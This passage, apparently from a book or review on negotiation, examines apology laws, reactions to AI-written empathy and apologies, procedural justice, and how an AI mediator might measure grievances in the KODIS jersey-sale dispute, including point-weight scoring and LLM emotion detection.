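Lawyers have traditionally told clients not to apologize, because the other side can use an admission of fault in court. *Apology Within a Moral Dialectic*, a reply to Robbennolt, describes a movement to change the rules of evidence so people can apologize safely. Most American states now have such a law, often written with doctors in mind.

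These laws have not clearly reduced malpractice liability. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied eight years of claims from a national insurer in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). For surgeons, the laws made no substantial difference. For doctors who did not regularly operate, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. (Ho and Elaine Liu had found more encouraging results in *Does Sorry Work?*, published in 2011, including faster settlements.)

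Yet some hospitals that admit their mistakes have had fewer malpractice claims. The University of Michigan's health system began to investigate injuries itself, tell patients what it found, and apologize and offer compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims there fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not explain the whole drop. In a 2018 study of four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programs, Kachalia and colleagues found that liability improved at some and did not worsen at any.

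Both findings can be true, because apology laws do much less than disclosure programs. They keep certain words out of court, but they don't make anyone investigate, admit fault or pay. Most of the state laws protect only expressions of sympathy, which did little good in Robbennolt's experiments and may offend a patient who knows the doctor was to blame. Even a full apology can cause a lawsuit if it tells the patient about an error they hadn't suspected and comes without an offer of compensation. This could explain the difference between surgeons and other doctors, since patients are more likely to notice on their own that an operation went wrong.

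Under the signaling model, legal protection might also weaken apologies by making them less risky to give. Robbennolt tested this by telling some participants that the cyclist's words could be used in court and others that they could not. Participants took this into account when judging the cyclist's motives, but found the protected apology just as sincere. Legal protection therefore does not necessarily make an apology seem less sincere, at least to people reading a short story about an accident.

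### Comfort from a machine

An AI system can write a fluent, considerate apology in seconds. Most evidence on how people react to such writing concerns empathetic replies, which show understanding and care.

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply from either a person or an AI. The researchers also varied whether the reply was labeled as human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people who received correctly labeled replies felt equally heard by either source.

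In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues isolated the effect of believing that a human wrote a reply. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, they gave people replies written by AI and attributed some of them to a human. People found the replies attributed to a human more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected, without prompting, that a supposedly human writer had used AI also found the reply less empathic.

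Labeling a reply as AI-written doesn't always cancel the advantage of better writing. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose repeatedly between truthfully labeled human and AI replies. In the first three studies, people chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. They nonetheless rated the AI replies higher. The gap was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 points when the human replies were selected for quality and included some by trained crisis responders.

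People rated only the replies they had chosen, so those who disliked AI contributed fewer ratings of its replies. Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. This fits poorly with the signaling model, because the AI's replies took only seconds to produce. Readers apparently judged effort from the text itself, and they may stop doing so as they get used to machines that write well. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warned in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume AI wrote all of them.

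### Apologies that AI writes or delivers

Findings about empathy apply only partly to apologies. A stranger, and perhaps a machine, can comfort the jersey buyer, but only the seller can take back what the seller did. An apology from anyone else, however well written, is at best an expression of sympathy.

The source of an apology affects how people judge it. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed more than 1,300 Americans personal messages written by AI, including an apology. Participants who were told that AI wrote the messages judged the sender less favorably, Molnar reports in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* (2026). Most of those who were told nothing about the source never considered that it might be AI. An apology secretly written by AI is therefore likely to work as long as the recipient doesn't find out.

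Having a person approve the draft may not remove the penalty. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found advice less empathic when its label named both a human and an AI than when it named only a human. The joint label lowered perceived empathy as much as naming the AI alone. The effect was small, and the study tested medical advice rather than apologies. But an apology depends more on the writer's sincerity than advice does, so the penalty is unlikely to be smaller for apologies.

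An AI could instead help the principal find their own words. *Human 2.0?* (2026), a review, describes a randomized trial in which AI suggestions helped people respond with more empathy to those seeking support. People who had found this difficult benefited most, and the trial found no sign that they relied too heavily on the tool. For an apology, the AI could ask the seller what happened, point out that a draft omits who was at fault, and leave the writing to the seller.

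Chatbots also apologize for their own mistakes. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, reports that people find an AI more likeable and intelligent when its apology seems sincere, but that users in one study were dissatisfied with a chatbot's apology because it seemed unnatural. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a chatbot arguably can't apologize if apologizing requires beliefs and intentions. One reply draws on Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller's idea of "quasi-testimony," machine output that people treat much like a person's word, although it doesn't come from a speaker with beliefs.

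Part of this dispute doesn't matter to negotiation. When an AI has given a customer the wrong delivery date, it can truthfully say the date was wrong, correct it, and explain what the company will do. That gives the customer much of what they need, whether or not it counts as an apology. But "I feel terrible about this" adds a claim about an inner state that neither the company nor the customer can check.

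### When an agent may apologize for its principal

An AI that represents the jersey seller can deliver the seller's apology, as a lawyer or a letter can. If the seller has admitted the mistake and wants to apologize, the AI might write: "The seller has asked me to tell you that they sent the wrong jersey, that it was their fault, and that they are sorry." This wording makes clear that the apology is the seller's and that the AI is delivering it on their behalf.

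The AI needs the seller's permission to apologize, even if it can predict that an apology would save the deal. If the seller doesn't regret anything, apologizing on their behalf is a lie about what they think. The apology may also have legal consequences for the seller, because courts can treat an authorized representative's statement as the client's own admission, although rules of evidence often protect what people say in settlement talks. A company can't count on blaming the software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a grieving customer.

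Before an AI apologizes on a seller's behalf, the seller should approve which act it admits, how much blame it accepts and what it promises. General permission to "be polite" or "do what it takes to settle" doesn't cover these specifics. The AI should also ask whether the seller would still stand by the apology if the buyer quoted it in public. A seller who believes that the listing never named Bryant may consider a full apology dishonorable, and the point systems used to score negotiations tend to leave this out.

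Sometimes the seller wants to settle but isn't sorry. The AI can still offer a truthful acknowledgement that the jersey was not the one the buyer expected, a full refund, and the withdrawal of the word "fraud." The seller can agree to all of these without feeling remorse. By Hieronymi's reasoning, these steps would take back some of what the seller's conduct expressed, and a buyer who mainly wants their name cleared may be satisfied. The AI should avoid vague regret that leaves out obvious blame, the kind of apology that did worst in Robbennolt's experiments.

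The AI can't substitute its own remorse for the seller's, whether or not AI systems have feelings, because even an AI that felt deep regret would be regretting someone else's act. The buyer resents what the seller did and said, and the AI can't retract it. A mediator has the same limitation with both parties, and has to be careful not to turn one side's "I wish this hadn't happened" into an admission when passing it on.

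Delegating an apology may also make it less convincing. The buyer may be persuaded partly by the fact that the seller found it hard to apologize, and an AI that handles the whole matter removes that evidence. This hardly matters for a minor error, where a prompt correction with a refund is probably better than a personal letter a week later. After a serious insult, the AI may help its principal more by arranging for the two people to speak.

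A company whose AI handles thousands of complaints has one more reason to limit apologies, because the system can send them with almost no effort and could end up apologizing to the same customer every time something goes wrong. The Uber results suggest keeping a record of past apologies and, by the third failure, fixing the problem before apologizing again.

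## Fair procedure: being heard and treated with respect

The way people reach a settlement can create or prevent a grievance, whatever the terms. New Jersey officials learned this in the 1980s, when they tried to clear the state's crowded civil courts by sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration. Each side told its story at a short, informal hearing, and the arbitrator gave a decision that either side could reject. More cases ended in a hearing, and cases took longer to finish, although officials had expected arbitration to speed them up.

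MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, explains that the parties had settled 92% of these cases privately, so few had gone to trial. When arbitration was offered, private settlements fell to 45%. Litigants most often said they wanted to "tell my side of the story," which they rated above winning or saving money. People may like to describe their motives that way, and a hearing also let anyone who expected to win get a ruling cheaply. Still, officials who had considered only cost and delay wrongly predicted how litigants would respond.

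Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision or agreement was reached, as distinct from what it gives. A jersey buyer might get a full refund from a mediator who kept interrupting, or nothing after a careful hearing. Hollander-Blumoff (2017), in *Fairness Beyond the Adversary System*, lists four things that people look for:

- voice, the chance to tell their side
- neutrality, meaning an unbiased process that follows a neutral rule
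- courteous and respectful treatment
- trustworthy motives, meaning that whoever runs the process wants to be fair

A mediator can have trustworthy motives without being neutral, and vice versa. A mediator may sincerely want to be fair but follow a rule that favors sellers, or may treat both sides identically while caring only about closing the case.

These judgments are correlated with what people later do. MacCoun describes a study of arbitration in federal courts in nine states, where litigants' decisions to accept an award were more closely related to how fair they found the process than to the size of the award (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). In a survey of 996 people who had been fired or laid off, treatment during the dismissal was a better predictor of who would sue than the money they could expect to win. In a study of mediation by Dean Pruitt and colleagues, how fair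 people found the process was a better predictor of whether they were keeping to the agreement after six months than how happy they were with its terms.

### Control or standing

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research with *Procedural Justice* (1975). They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the evidence and arguments that go into the decision.

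| Procedure | Who presents the case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties, with the mediator's guidance | The parties |
| Adversarial trial | The parties | A judge or jury |
| Inquisitorial hearing | An investigator | The investigator |

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of resolving them, without using words such as "lawyer" and "judge" in the instructions. A strong majority thought the adversarial procedure was the fairest. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people who must let someone else decide want to keep control of the process because that control helps them get a fair result.

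Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people learn where they stand in their community from how an authority treats them. A judge who listens politely to a losing party still shows that the party counts as a full member. *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997) reports studies in which students from the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recalled real conflicts, and American and Japanese students judged ways of settling an imaginary one. Recognition of status, trust and neutrality affected their judgments of fairness in much the same way in each group.

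If fair treatment matters because it shows people their standing in a group, it should matter less to people who don't care about belonging to that group. A survey of union members about conflicts with their supervisors found that fair treatment generally went with accepting the supervisor's decision, but not among members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. By the same reasoning, courtesy from an AI might count for less than courtesy from a judge, because the AI doesn't belong to a community that could accept or reject anyone.

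Lind and Kees van den Bos later added that people judge a result by the process when they have nothing to compare the result with. In their experiments, having a say mattered less to people who knew what others had received. Negotiated settlements are often secret, so the parties may judge them largely by how the talks felt.

### Speaking after the decision

In most disputes, speaking can help a person win, so Thibaut and Walker's explanation and Lind and Tyler's both predict that people will value the chance to speak. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated speaking from influence over the outcome, using an experiment in which 179 undergraduates did tasks and the experimenter set their workload.

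One group had no say. A second group heard a demanding plan, gave their opinions, and then received a schedule closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that the decision was final, invited their comments anyway, listened, and calmly repeated the original plan.

People in the third group rated the procedure fairer than the people who never spoke did, even though the experimenter had told them they had nothing to gain by speaking. This suggests that voice matters for more than its influence on the result. The group that spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings.

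Influence therefore seems to matter too, but the comparison exaggerates its importance because the people who spoke before the decision also ended up with less work. The third group also felt more in control than the silent group, even though they controlled nothing, so their reaction doesn't prove that people value being heard for its own sake. Lind and colleagues found that this feeling of control explained part of the benefit of voice but not all of it.

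The workload was trivial, and nobody had wronged the students. People with a strong moral view of the right result may care less about procedure. Linda Skitka and David Houston found that people who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence considered a conviction unfair however well the court had run the trial. A party with a sacred value at stake may likewise consider a proposal to give it up unfair, even from an excellent mediator.

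### Fair treatment between negotiators

Negotiators have no judge to treat them fairly, and they hardly expect neutrality from an opponent. Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler (2008), in *Procedural justice in negotiation*, ran two studies of law students playing opposing lawyers to test whether fair process still matters. According to Hollander-Blumoff's *Just Negotiation*, students who thought the process was fairer were more enthusiastic about recommending the settlement to their client and found the talks more pleasant and collaborative.

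In the first study, where one side's gain was mostly the other's loss, perceived fairness was unrelated to who got more money. In the second, where there was more room for both sides to gain, a fairer process was associated with a more even division of the gains and, according to Hollander-Blumoff's later summary, with more information sharing and more total value.

In *Formation of Procedural Justice Judgments in Legal Negotiation*, Hollander-Blumoff (2016) examined what makes the negotiation process seem fair, using data from 330 law students who represented a homeowner or a contractor in a dispute over a building contract. The table shows how closely their ratings of behavior were related to their ratings of overall fairness.

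| What the student reported | Correlation with perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| I was courteous and respectful | 0.49 |
| My partner was courteous and respectful | 0.46 |
| My partner let me speak and listened | 0.35 |
| My partner was trustworthy | 0.35 |
| I let my partner speak and listened | 0.30 |
| The outcome rested on facts, not bias | 0.30 |
| I was trustworthy | 0.13 |

It is odd that students' own courtesy comes first. People who enjoyed the talks may have thought well of everything about them, including their own behavior. Personality may matter as well. Brockner and Bianchi's *In the Eyes of the Beholder* found that more trusting people saw more fairness even when everyone received the same information about the procedure. Correlations like these can't show that better treatment would make the same person more willing to settle.

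Observers also coded videos of 107 of the negotiations, which avoids some of this problem. Students rated the process as less fair when their partners interrupted more (a correlation of 0.24) or were more contentious (0.18). But the coders agreed poorly about interruptions, so the 0.24 is rough.

Two of the results matter for mediators. When students talked about what an arbitrator would probably decide, both the speaker and the listener tended to give lower fairness ratings. Mediators often make such forecasts to help parties be more realistic. The students heard them only from opponents, and they may sound less threatening from a neutral party. Students may also have made more of these forecasts when talks were already failing, which could explain the lower ratings. Students were also poor judges of how well they had listened. Their ratings of how much they had let a partner speak correlated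 at only 0.12 with the partner's own ratings.

### Fairness in peace agreements

Governments and rebel groups negotiate for much higher stakes than law students. In *Distributive Justice and the Durability of Peace Agreements* (2011), Daniel Druckman and Cecilia Albin studied 16 peace agreements from the early 1990s. They rated how difficult each conflict was, how central four principles of fair distribution (equality, proportionality, compensation and need) were to the agreement, and how well the agreement lasted over five years. Difficult conflicts made agreements less durable, but the effect was smaller when these principles were central, and equality accounted for most of that difference.

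In *Equality Matters* (2012), Albin and Druckman also examined the fairness of the talks themselves, using criteria that included transparency and fair representation. Fairer peace talks tended to produce agreements based on equality, and those agreements lasted longer. The equality of the agreements explained the link between fair talks and lasting peace. Wagner and Druckman (2010) used similar ideas to assess what international climate talks could learn from the 2009 Copenhagen conference.

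In these cases, a fair process seems to have helped by producing fairer terms, much as Thibaut and Walker would have expected. But 16 agreements is a small sample, and parties who sincerely want peace may both negotiate fairly and keep their word. A mediator who imposed the same procedures on less willing parties might not get the same result.

### Whether people think an AI can be fair

Most experiments on whether people see AI as fair have studied systems that make decisions. Min Kyung Lee compared human managers with algorithms in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018). People found the two about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but thought algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating workers. David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon reported similar distrust in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), and linked it to a belief that algorithms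 reduce people to numbers and ignore their circumstances.

The same gap appears in courts. In two experiments with 1,822 participants, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found that people expected an algorithmic judge to be faster and cheaper but trusted a human judge more (*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, 2022). Trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complex, as disputes over a grievance often are.

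In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia looked for ways to close the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. People considered an AI judge fairer if it held a hearing and gave a decision they could understand. An AI judge that did both seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. People's preference for human judges had more to do with expected accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts that an AI would let them speak or understand their perspective. This is some evidence against the idea that people reject AI judges because a machine cannot recognize their standing.

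In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues examined the separate effects of three safeguards that companies often combine. They asked 267 people about an algorithm that decided on loans. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

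Yet Henrietta Lyons and colleagues found in *What's the Appeal?* (2022) that people who wanted an algorithm's decision reviewed preferred a human reviewer, and thought a review fairest when they could take part in it. These results may be compatible, because applicants can talk to a person who hears their appeal but may never have contact with an overseer. A company that adds a human overseer to its AI, but gives applicants no way to talk to that person, may be paying for a less useful safeguard than a human appeal.

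Only one of these systems, an algorithm that helped groups divide goods, resembled a mediator. Lee tested it with Anuraag Jain and others in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019). Telling people which standard of fairness the algorithm used did not make the division seem fairer. Showing them how it had reached the result had mixed effects, perhaps because a clear explanation can also expose a bad deal. The division consistently seemed fairer when the group could change it.

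An AI mediator should therefore present its proposals as drafts that the parties can change. It starts with an advantage over an AI judge, because each side can refuse its suggestions. But participants in most of these experiments only imagined being affected, before or just as chatbots came into wide use. People who now talk to AI every day may judge it differently.

### Cheap listening

If people feel better treated when they speak to someone who has already decided, as the experiment on voice after a decision suggests, an organization can reduce complaints by listening and changing nothing. MacCoun discusses this as a form of "false consciousness," a Marxist term for people's failure to see how a system works against them.

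MacCoun describes a case in which lawyers had agreed on a settlement in a judge's presence, but one of them worried that the plaintiff would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. On another occasion, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

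Goffman described such tactics in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), an essay that compares store complaint departments to con artists calming their victims. An AI makes these tactics much cheaper. A shop that never refunds more than $50 could give every angry customer an hour of patient attention at almost no cost. The customers with the least power may be the easiest to satisfy this way. In *The Relationship Between Justice and Status in Dispute Resolution*, Welsh, a longtime supporter of procedural justice, finds "worrisome implications" in research suggesting that some people are ready to lose as long as they can do it with dignity.

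One defense is that listening has value even when it changes nothing. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe has argued that consulting people about what is done to them treats them as persons rather than things. The plaintiff in the empty courtroom may have wanted what she got, and nothing in MacCoun's account suggests the settlement was bad. Hollander-Blumoff points out that students who felt fairly treated did not get systematically worse deals. But those students had similar power and argued with each other, whereas the objection concerns organizations that design the procedure and have a stake in the result.

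A stronger reply is that voice is fair only when it can affect the result. Suppose the plaintiff had mentioned an injury that the lawyers had overlooked. If the judge would have thanked her and repeated the terms instead of reopening the settlement, the hearing was only for show. Listening to people without the power to change the result can also backfire. Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that having a say could make people angrier about an unfair outcome once they learned that a peer also thought it unfair.

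Honesty about the limits is necessary but may not be enough, because the students who spoke after the decision felt more in control even though they knew it was final. An AI that represents the shop should tell the customer that $50 is the most it can offer and where to go for more. A mediator has a further duty to run a process in which both parties' statements count, because both rely on it to do so.

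### Checks for an AI mediator

A developer can test whether a party's statement makes a difference to an AI mediator by rerunning the same case, which is impossible with a human mediation. The developer first picks facts that ought to matter, such as the buyer's screenshot of the original listing, then has the mediator handle the case many times with the screenshot and many times without it. Suppose the average proposed refund is $65 with the screenshot and $45 without it. The evidence then affected the proposal. If both averages were $45, the buyer's chance to present evidence was a formality.

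The same method can test neutrality. The mediator's proposals should stay about the same if testers swap the parties' names or translate their messages into another language. The same applies if testers rewrite one side's account in an angrier tone without changing the facts, unless the mediator is only forecasting what that side will accept.

To give both parties a voice, the mediator should hear them before it drafts a proposal, then let each respond to the other's account and to the draft. The developer can check how often the mediator changes the draft when a response raises a relevant new fact. The mediator should also summarize each party's complaint and ask whether the summary is right, because negotiators are unreliable judges of how well they listen.

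The mediator's motives are harder to test from the transcript, so the parties need to know who pays for it and what behavior its developer rewards. If a marketplace trains it to close as many cases as possible, it may learn to press whichever side gives in more easily. Telling the parties what others received in similar disputes would help them judge a proposal by its terms rather than by how pleasant the conversation was.

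Satisfaction scores alone cannot show whether a mediator is fair. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind found that people choose a procedure beforehand based on whether they expect a good result, but afterwards judge it mostly by how they were treated. A survey at the end of a mediation, such as the Subjective Value Inventory, will therefore reflect how the parties were treated more than the terms they agreed to.

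A marketplace could test whether its mediator's listening pacifies customers into accepting less by giving a randomly chosen group longer hearings. Independent reviewers would then compare both groups' settlements with the evidence in each case. If the customers with longer hearings were happier and their settlements matched the evidence at least as well, the listening would have done them some good. If they were happier but accepted smaller refunds for equally strong complaints, the marketplace would be saving money by making them feel respected.

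## How an AI can measure a grievance, and how parties can exaggerate it

An AI mediator has to estimate how much each complaint matters to the person making it. It can ask the parties to put numbers on what they want, ask them afterwards how the negotiation felt, or look for emotion in their messages. None of these methods measures grievance directly, and parties who expect their answers to affect the settlement have a reason to exaggerate.

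### Dividing 100 points

Hale and colleagues score a KODIS settlement by multiplying the points a participant gave each issue by how fully that person got what they wanted, then adding up the results:

U = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + w₄ℓ₄

Each w is the weight a person gives an issue, and each ℓ is the level they achieve on it, from 0 (the worst result) to 1 (the best). A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides.

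Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, reused the jersey dispute to test AI mediators, who could see both sides' points. They report these average weights:

| Issue | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refund (buyer wants it, seller wants to avoid it) | 57 | 38.9 |
| Getting the other side's review removed | 16 | 30.3 |
| Keeping one's own review | 14 | 15.7 |
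| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 |

Suppose the seller pays half the refund and both sides remove their reviews. The buyer scores 0.5 × 57 + 16 = 44.5, and the seller scores 0.5 × 38.9 + 30.3 = 49.75. If they also apologize to each other, both do better:

| Settlement | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half refund, both reviews removed | 44.5 | 49.75 | 94.25 |
| The same, with mutual apologies | 57.5 | 64.85 | 122.35 |
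| Full refund, reviews removed, mutual apologies | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
| No refund, reviews removed, mutual apologies | 29 | 84.3 | 113.3 |

Participants often refuse to apologize, even though they earn points for receiving an apology and lose nothing for giving one. In one KODIS dialogue, a seller told the buyer, "I will offer you no apology," and didn't want one in return.

An AI mediator could correct this by asking each side how much they would lose by apologizing. If the seller would lose 20 points of honor, the half-refund deal with mutual apologies would be worth 44.85 to the seller, which is less than the same deal without apologies. The seller would also lose more by apologizing than the 13 points the buyer would gain from it.

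### How much room there is for a trade

Hale and colleagues also use the weights to estimate integrative potential, the room for both sides to gain by trading issues. They treat each person's four weights as a vector and calculate

integrative potential = 1 − (B · S) / (|B| × |S|)

B · S is the sum, over all issues, of the buyer's weight times the seller's weight, and |B| and |S| are the lengths of the two vectors. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions. Integrative potential is 0 in that case and 1 when the two sides put their points on entirely different issues.

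With the average weights, B · S is 3,118.2 and the lengths are 62.2 and 53.9, so integrative potential is about 0.07. Matching the weights by the review they concern, instead of by row in the first table, gives about 0.08. Integrative potential is very low because both sides care most about the refund. But individual sellers varied a lot, so some pairs had much more to trade.

The measure can also miss gains completely. If both sides put all 100 points on receiving an apology, their weights are identical, so integrative potential is 0. Yet under the scoring rule, each side could get all 100 points if both apologized. An AI mediator that used the measure to decide whether a dispute was worth mediating might give up on one that two apologies could settle.

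### Whether the points reflect what people want

The KODIS bonus depended on the points participants chose to give each issue, so it could reward them for misreporting their priorities. Someone who cared only about the bonus should have put all 100 points on whatever the other side was most likely to concede. The averages suggest that most people didn't do this, since buyers put most of their points on the refund, which sellers most wanted to avoid paying.

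People's priorities may also change as they talk. Hale and Gratch asked participants to restate their preferences after the dispute, and the average rank correlation with their earlier answers was only 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. Some participants may have forgotten their first answers, adjusted their goals to fit what they got, or discovered during the dispute that an apology mattered more than they had expected.

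*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reviews earlier systems that suggested better deals based on preferences people had entered before negotiating. In a study of one such system, users said the suggestions no longer appealed to them because their preferences had shifted. An AI mediator should therefore ask about preferences again before it proposes a settlement, especially after an insult or an apology.

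### Asking how the negotiation felt

Points describe what a person wants from a settlement, but not how they feel about the way it was reached. *What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) introduced the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire that people fill out after negotiating. It measures subjective value, which is how a negotiator feels about the outcome, the process, the relationship and their own conduct.

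The researchers began by asking 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what they had valued in past negotiations. Half never mentioned the tangible terms. Very few mentioned an acknowledgement of wrongdoing, as would be expected when most negotiations don't involve a past wrong. But in business negotiations, those who did mention it gave it an average importance of 6.6, compared with 5.4 for the terms of the agreement. This suggests that an acknowledgement can matter a great deal to someone who wants one.

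The final questionnaire has 16 questions, divided into four groups and answered on a seven-point scale. Curhan and colleagues gave it to students who had negotiated a sale of recycling equipment, and compared their answers with the points they had earned.

| Feelings about | Example of what it asks | Correlation with points earned |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Whether the terms benefited them | 0.25 |
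| The self | Whether they lost face | −0.06 |
| The process | Whether the other side listened | 0.16 |
| The relationship | Whether they trust the other side | 0.05 |

Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and it was weak. Students had only a rough idea of how well they had done, and their sense of having lost face was almost unrelated to their score. An AI mediator therefore can't tell from the terms of a deal whether someone left feeling humiliated.

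The feelings also predicted later choices. Weeks after the negotiation, the students rated their earlier counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grade. Students with higher subjective value gave their counterparts higher ratings (a standardized coefficient of 0.42), while the points they had earned made almost no difference (0.05). In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better after the first round did better in the second, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for first-round results.

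The inventory is a limited measure of grievance. None of its questions cover whether the other side did anything wrong before the talks. The questions about the self, which come closest to honor and face, are the least consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.63, compared with at least 0.85 for the other groups). The answers come too late to help with the negotiation they describe, although a developer can use them to improve later ones.

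Asking about feelings earlier might also cause problems. Curhan and colleagues describe an experiment by Conlon and Hunt, who showed negotiators their possible results as smiling and frowning faces instead of numbers. The negotiators became more emotionally involved, took longer and more often failed to agree. A mediator that keeps asking an angry buyer to rate their anger could have a similar effect.

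### Reading emotion in messages

An AI can look for emotion in a dispute without a questionnaire. Rakshit and colleagues had GPT-4o score every message in the KODIS disputes they studied by dividing a total weight of 1 among joy, anger, fear, sadness, surprise, compassion and a neutral label. The model took the earlier conversation into account. It labeled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as anger, whereas an older model that read each message in isolation had labeled it as joy.

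GPT-4o's average anger score for a dispute correlated at 0.54 with the frustration participants reported afterwards. This correlation is fairly strong and shows that the model can distinguish heated disputes from calm ones. Because it uses the average of both sides' frustration ratings, it is weaker evidence that the model can identify which party feels wronged.

The emotion scores also explained over 40% of the variation in some answers to the Subjective Value Inventory, mainly buyers' feelings about the process and their partner. The average across all four groups of questions was about 27%. In earlier research on deal-making, detected anger explained about 5% of the variation in satisfaction. Part of the increase came from using a better model, since the older one explained 11% on the same disputes. The figures don't show that emotion caused the dissatisfaction, because a bad settlement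 could cause both an angry last message and a low rating.

Hale and Gratch compared scores from a newer model, GPT-4.1, with human judgments. They selected 50 seller messages that the model had scored as at least partly emotional and had several people rate each one.

| Emotion | Correlation between GPT-4.1 and human raters |
|---|---|
| Anger | 0.58 |
| Compassion | 0.44 |
| Joy | 0.32 |
| Sadness | 0.10 |
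| Fear | 0.03 |

The model and the raters agreed moderately about anger and hardly at all about sadness and fear. Fifty messages is a small sample, and few of them may have expressed either sadness or fear. Still, the low agreement on fear is surprising given Rakshit and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's fear scores had a correlation of 0.36 with frustration. GPT-4o labeled questions such as "What if the shirt has been damaged?" as fear, where a human reader might see only a practical worry. Such a score can help predict frustration even if its label is wrong. But an AI mediator that took the label literally might reassure a buyer who was annoyed rather than afraid.

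A model could agree perfectly with human raters and still misidentify what the writer felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had other people and five language models label the same posts. On average, the models identified half of the emotions the writers had chosen, and 38% of the models' labels matched the writers' own. Human readers' labels were about as accurate, but they captured only 24% to 29% of the writers' emotions. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer did somewhat better than other readers.

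People often state their anger more plainly in disputes than in social media posts, and newer models may do better than these did. But no reader can recover a feeling that the writer left out. A seller who types "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD" may be furious or may just type that way, and a buyer who writes politely may be deeply hurt. An AI mediator should treat its reading as a guess and check it by asking, "Is it the money that bothers you most, or what the seller wrote about you?"

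### What people do when anger might pay

Parties can also change what they express. *Communication of anger versus disappointment in bargaining* (van Dijk, van Beest and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments at Leiden University in which students were told that an opponent had offered them 20 of 100 chips. The students rated their anger and disappointment from 0 to 100, then rated them again knowing that the opponent would see their answers before making a final offer.

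When students could report only anger, their average rating rose from 43.5 to 64.2. When they could report both anger and disappointment, they mainly exaggerated their disappointment, which rose from 58.5 to 72.9. The small rise in anger, from 38.1 to 44.1, could have been due to chance. Eduardo Andrade and Teck-Hua Ho had found similar exaggeration in *Gaming Emotions in Social Interactions* (2009).

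That average is small because some students exaggerated their anger and others played it down. The typical change in either direction was about 14 points, so a mediator can't correct for exaggeration by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's reported anger.

In a third experiment, power affected how much anger people expressed. By refusing the offer, some students could reduce their opponent's share by 90% while losing only 10% of their own. For others, the figures were reversed. The two groups felt about equally angry, but the powerful students reported an anger of 56.6 to their opponent, while the weak ones reported 39.1. A mediator that used expressed anger to measure grievance would have favored the stronger side.

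The participants were anonymous students moving a slider, with a few euros at stake. They had already given a private rating, which may have influenced the second one. People in real disputes express anger in words, which they may find harder to adjust than a slider. But they can now ask an AI to rewrite a complaint in whatever tone they think will work best.

### How a false report can change the settlement

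Exaggerated points can do more damage than exaggerated anger because a mediator may use the points directly in its calculations. For example, an AI mediator might propose the settlement with the highest total of reported points. With the average weights, it would propose a full refund, since the refund is worth 57 points to the buyer and avoiding it is worth 38.9 to the seller.

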